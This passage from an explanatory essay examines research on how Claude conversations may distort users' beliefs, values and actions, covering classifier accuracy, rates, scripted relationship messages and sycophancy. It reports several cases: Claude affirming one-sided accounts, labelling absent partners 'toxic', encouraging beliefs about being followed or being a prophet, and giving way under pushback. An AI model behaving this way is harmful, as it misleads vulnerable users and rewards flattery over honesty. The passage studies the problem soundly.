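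To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would pass unless the person's rating was "severe".

Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect classifier. The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which Opus found in about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those it rated. If it wrongly labeled 1% of harmless conversations severe, that alone could account for nearly all of them, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The rates could also be too low, because in a separate test the first filter threw out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against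 treating their rates as precise.

Anthropic gives the rates in its own summary of the research.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions at odds with one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Even small rates can mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had an assumed 100 million conversations a day, and they resembled the ones in this sample, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Nobody knows how well Claude's rates apply to other assistants. The severe cases also include conversations in which Claude encouraged people to believe that intelligence services were following them or that they were prophets, which are very different from a conversation about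 a difficult family visit.

Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), compared with under 1% for software development.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't disempower anyone by themselves but were associated with higher rates of disempowerment. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it to get through the day in 1 in 2,500, and submission to it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Some dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, one participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. These factors may not cause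 disempowerment, since a person in a crisis has more reason than most to ask someone what to do.

The man would probably not be rated severe. A severe rating for actions requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life, and he has asked for one text. Most of the changes an assistant might cause in how people understand themselves are probably rated mild or moderate, if the classifier detects them at all.

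### Verdicts on people who aren't there

Claude seldom made things up. It most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, most commonly about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In these conversations, users tended to build on each confirmation, so their claims grew as they talked.

Users who received moral verdicts tended to come back for another verdict on the same dispute instead of making ever larger claims. They asked "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?", and Claude, having heard only one side, told them that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes that they should leave. Users nearly always requested these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

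Under the classifier's instructions, if the man says his sister was rude and Claude agrees, this doesn't count as distorting his values, because the judgement was his, but it does count if Claude adds that she is a selfish person. A confident inference about the user, such as "this is burnout", counts as a factual claim about him, and potentially as a distortion of reality.

That seems right for burnout but is harder to apply to mixed feelings. If believing that one has them can make them partly real, as Moran argues, a false belief may soon stop being plainly false.

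### Scripts and regret

When users delegated actions to Claude, it most often wrote complete scripts, usually for personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude 50 to 100 times or more for the next message to send to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users appear to have sent the messages with few or no changes.

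The classifier found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. One summary describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages to partners, former partners or relatives and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

"It wasn't me" sounds like the alienation that Christman's test of autonomy is meant to detect, but the sender's regret also depends partly on how the message was received. After many of these messages, the other person had blocked or rejected the sender. Someone who has just damaged a relationship has a motive to say the words weren't his, while someone who gets a loving reply seldom returns to complain about the draft. If the man's sister answers with a warm apology, he may never ask himself whether he was hurt, even though the draft is no more his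 than if she had taken offence.

Many people who use AI to write personal messages see no problem with it. According to *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), they think a message is sincere if the feeling is theirs, even if the phrasing isn't. Recipients sometimes disagree. One asked, "Couldn't he have put even a LITTLE soul into the apology?" Others were reassured that their partner had tried to get it right. Most of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed also saw the use of AI as a sign of effort. One nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her.

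Distinguishing feeling from phrasing is a good defence for somebody who was sorry before he opened the app. It doesn't work for the man, because his draft supplied the hurt as well as the words for it. Yang and colleagues mention a common worry that AI misrepresents the writer's voice, but a message can sound exactly like the writer and score highly for ownership while stating a feeling he didn't have.

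### Approval ratings as a training signal

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

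Developers often train assistants using scores from a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will like. An assistant trained this way may learn to tell people they are right if they like hearing it. The thumbs ratings are only weak evidence for this, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody asked the same users to rate a more careful answer. Some users may have approved of Claude's patience, and would have approved just as much if it had disagreed with them.

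The researchers therefore directly tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to write 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking the assistant to confirm a claim or decide what the user should do, and collected 32 replies to each. Then they took the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured such replies and fallen if it disfavoured them.

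This preference model would therefore do little to encourage or prevent disempowering replies from Claude, at least in deliberately difficult conversations like these. The grader that classified the replies was also unreliable. It sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase may not protect the user much, since explicit warnings did little in the autocomplete experiments.

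### Why the rates may have risen

In the same feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out at about that time, but the increase continued over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models can fully explain it.

Personal subjects also became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either, since the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback. The rise could also be a side effect of better models. If fewer people complain about broken code, emotional conversations make up a larger share of the feedback without becoming more frequent. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart and don't blame any particular model.

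### What Anthropic changed

No one seems to have published a replication with another company's assistant, although Sharma and colleagues released their classifier instructions to make comparisons possible. The closest follow-up is Anthropic's own study of personal guidance, which measured sycophancy (agreeing with or praising people too much). An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships.

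Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15%. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. That difference is a problem for Sharma's classifier, which generally treats pushback as a sign that users are thinking for themselves, because users can also push back until they get the answer they want.

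Anthropic then wrote practice conversations with this kind of pressure and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. To test the model, researchers had it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the practice conversations, because much else changed between the two models.

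In one of these conversations, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 answered that the texts weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This answer was better and used the person's own words as evidence, but it also interpreted the person, when the question was about the texts. An assistant that flatters its users less may interpret them more, which could help them or give them another confident description to accept.

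Anthropic accepts that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, since many users ask Claude to decide for them. Its safeguards mostly examine single exchanges, and it suggests looking for patterns across a user's conversations. This could reveal someone who asks Claude to judge every quarrel they have, but Anthropic would have to keep track of those quarrels.

### What a transcript leaves out

Nobody could tell from the man's transcript whether he was already preparing to tell his sister that she had hurt him, or whether he thought the sofa was the problem until he read the draft. Anthropic likewise says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In its study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support. Some of the others may have had nobody else to ask, or only a friend with worse judgement.

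Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so if the man came back in March and said his sister "always does this", they couldn't have compared it with what he said in December. They could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation. A person who accepts an interpretation, likes it and repeats it to friends for years leaves no sign of a problem. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in the December sample, but they warn that there may have been some.

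The researchers think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low for this reason. That is plausible, but false alarms would make the figures too high, and they had checked this part of the classifier on only a handful of examples. The transcripts also miss benefits. Someone who asked Claude about a quarrel, calmed down and rang his mother would have had no reason to report it.

Experiments can answer some of the questions about cause. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which people became less willing to repair real conflicts after interacting with a sycophantic AI. This is evidence that such an AI can affect what people intend to do about a relationship, but it doesn't show whether they also came to remember the quarrel differently.

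Anthropic proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance, which would show what they did with it. But in an interview a month later, the man would describe the visit as he saw it by then, perhaps partly in the assistant's words. The researchers would also need his own account from before he opened the chat.
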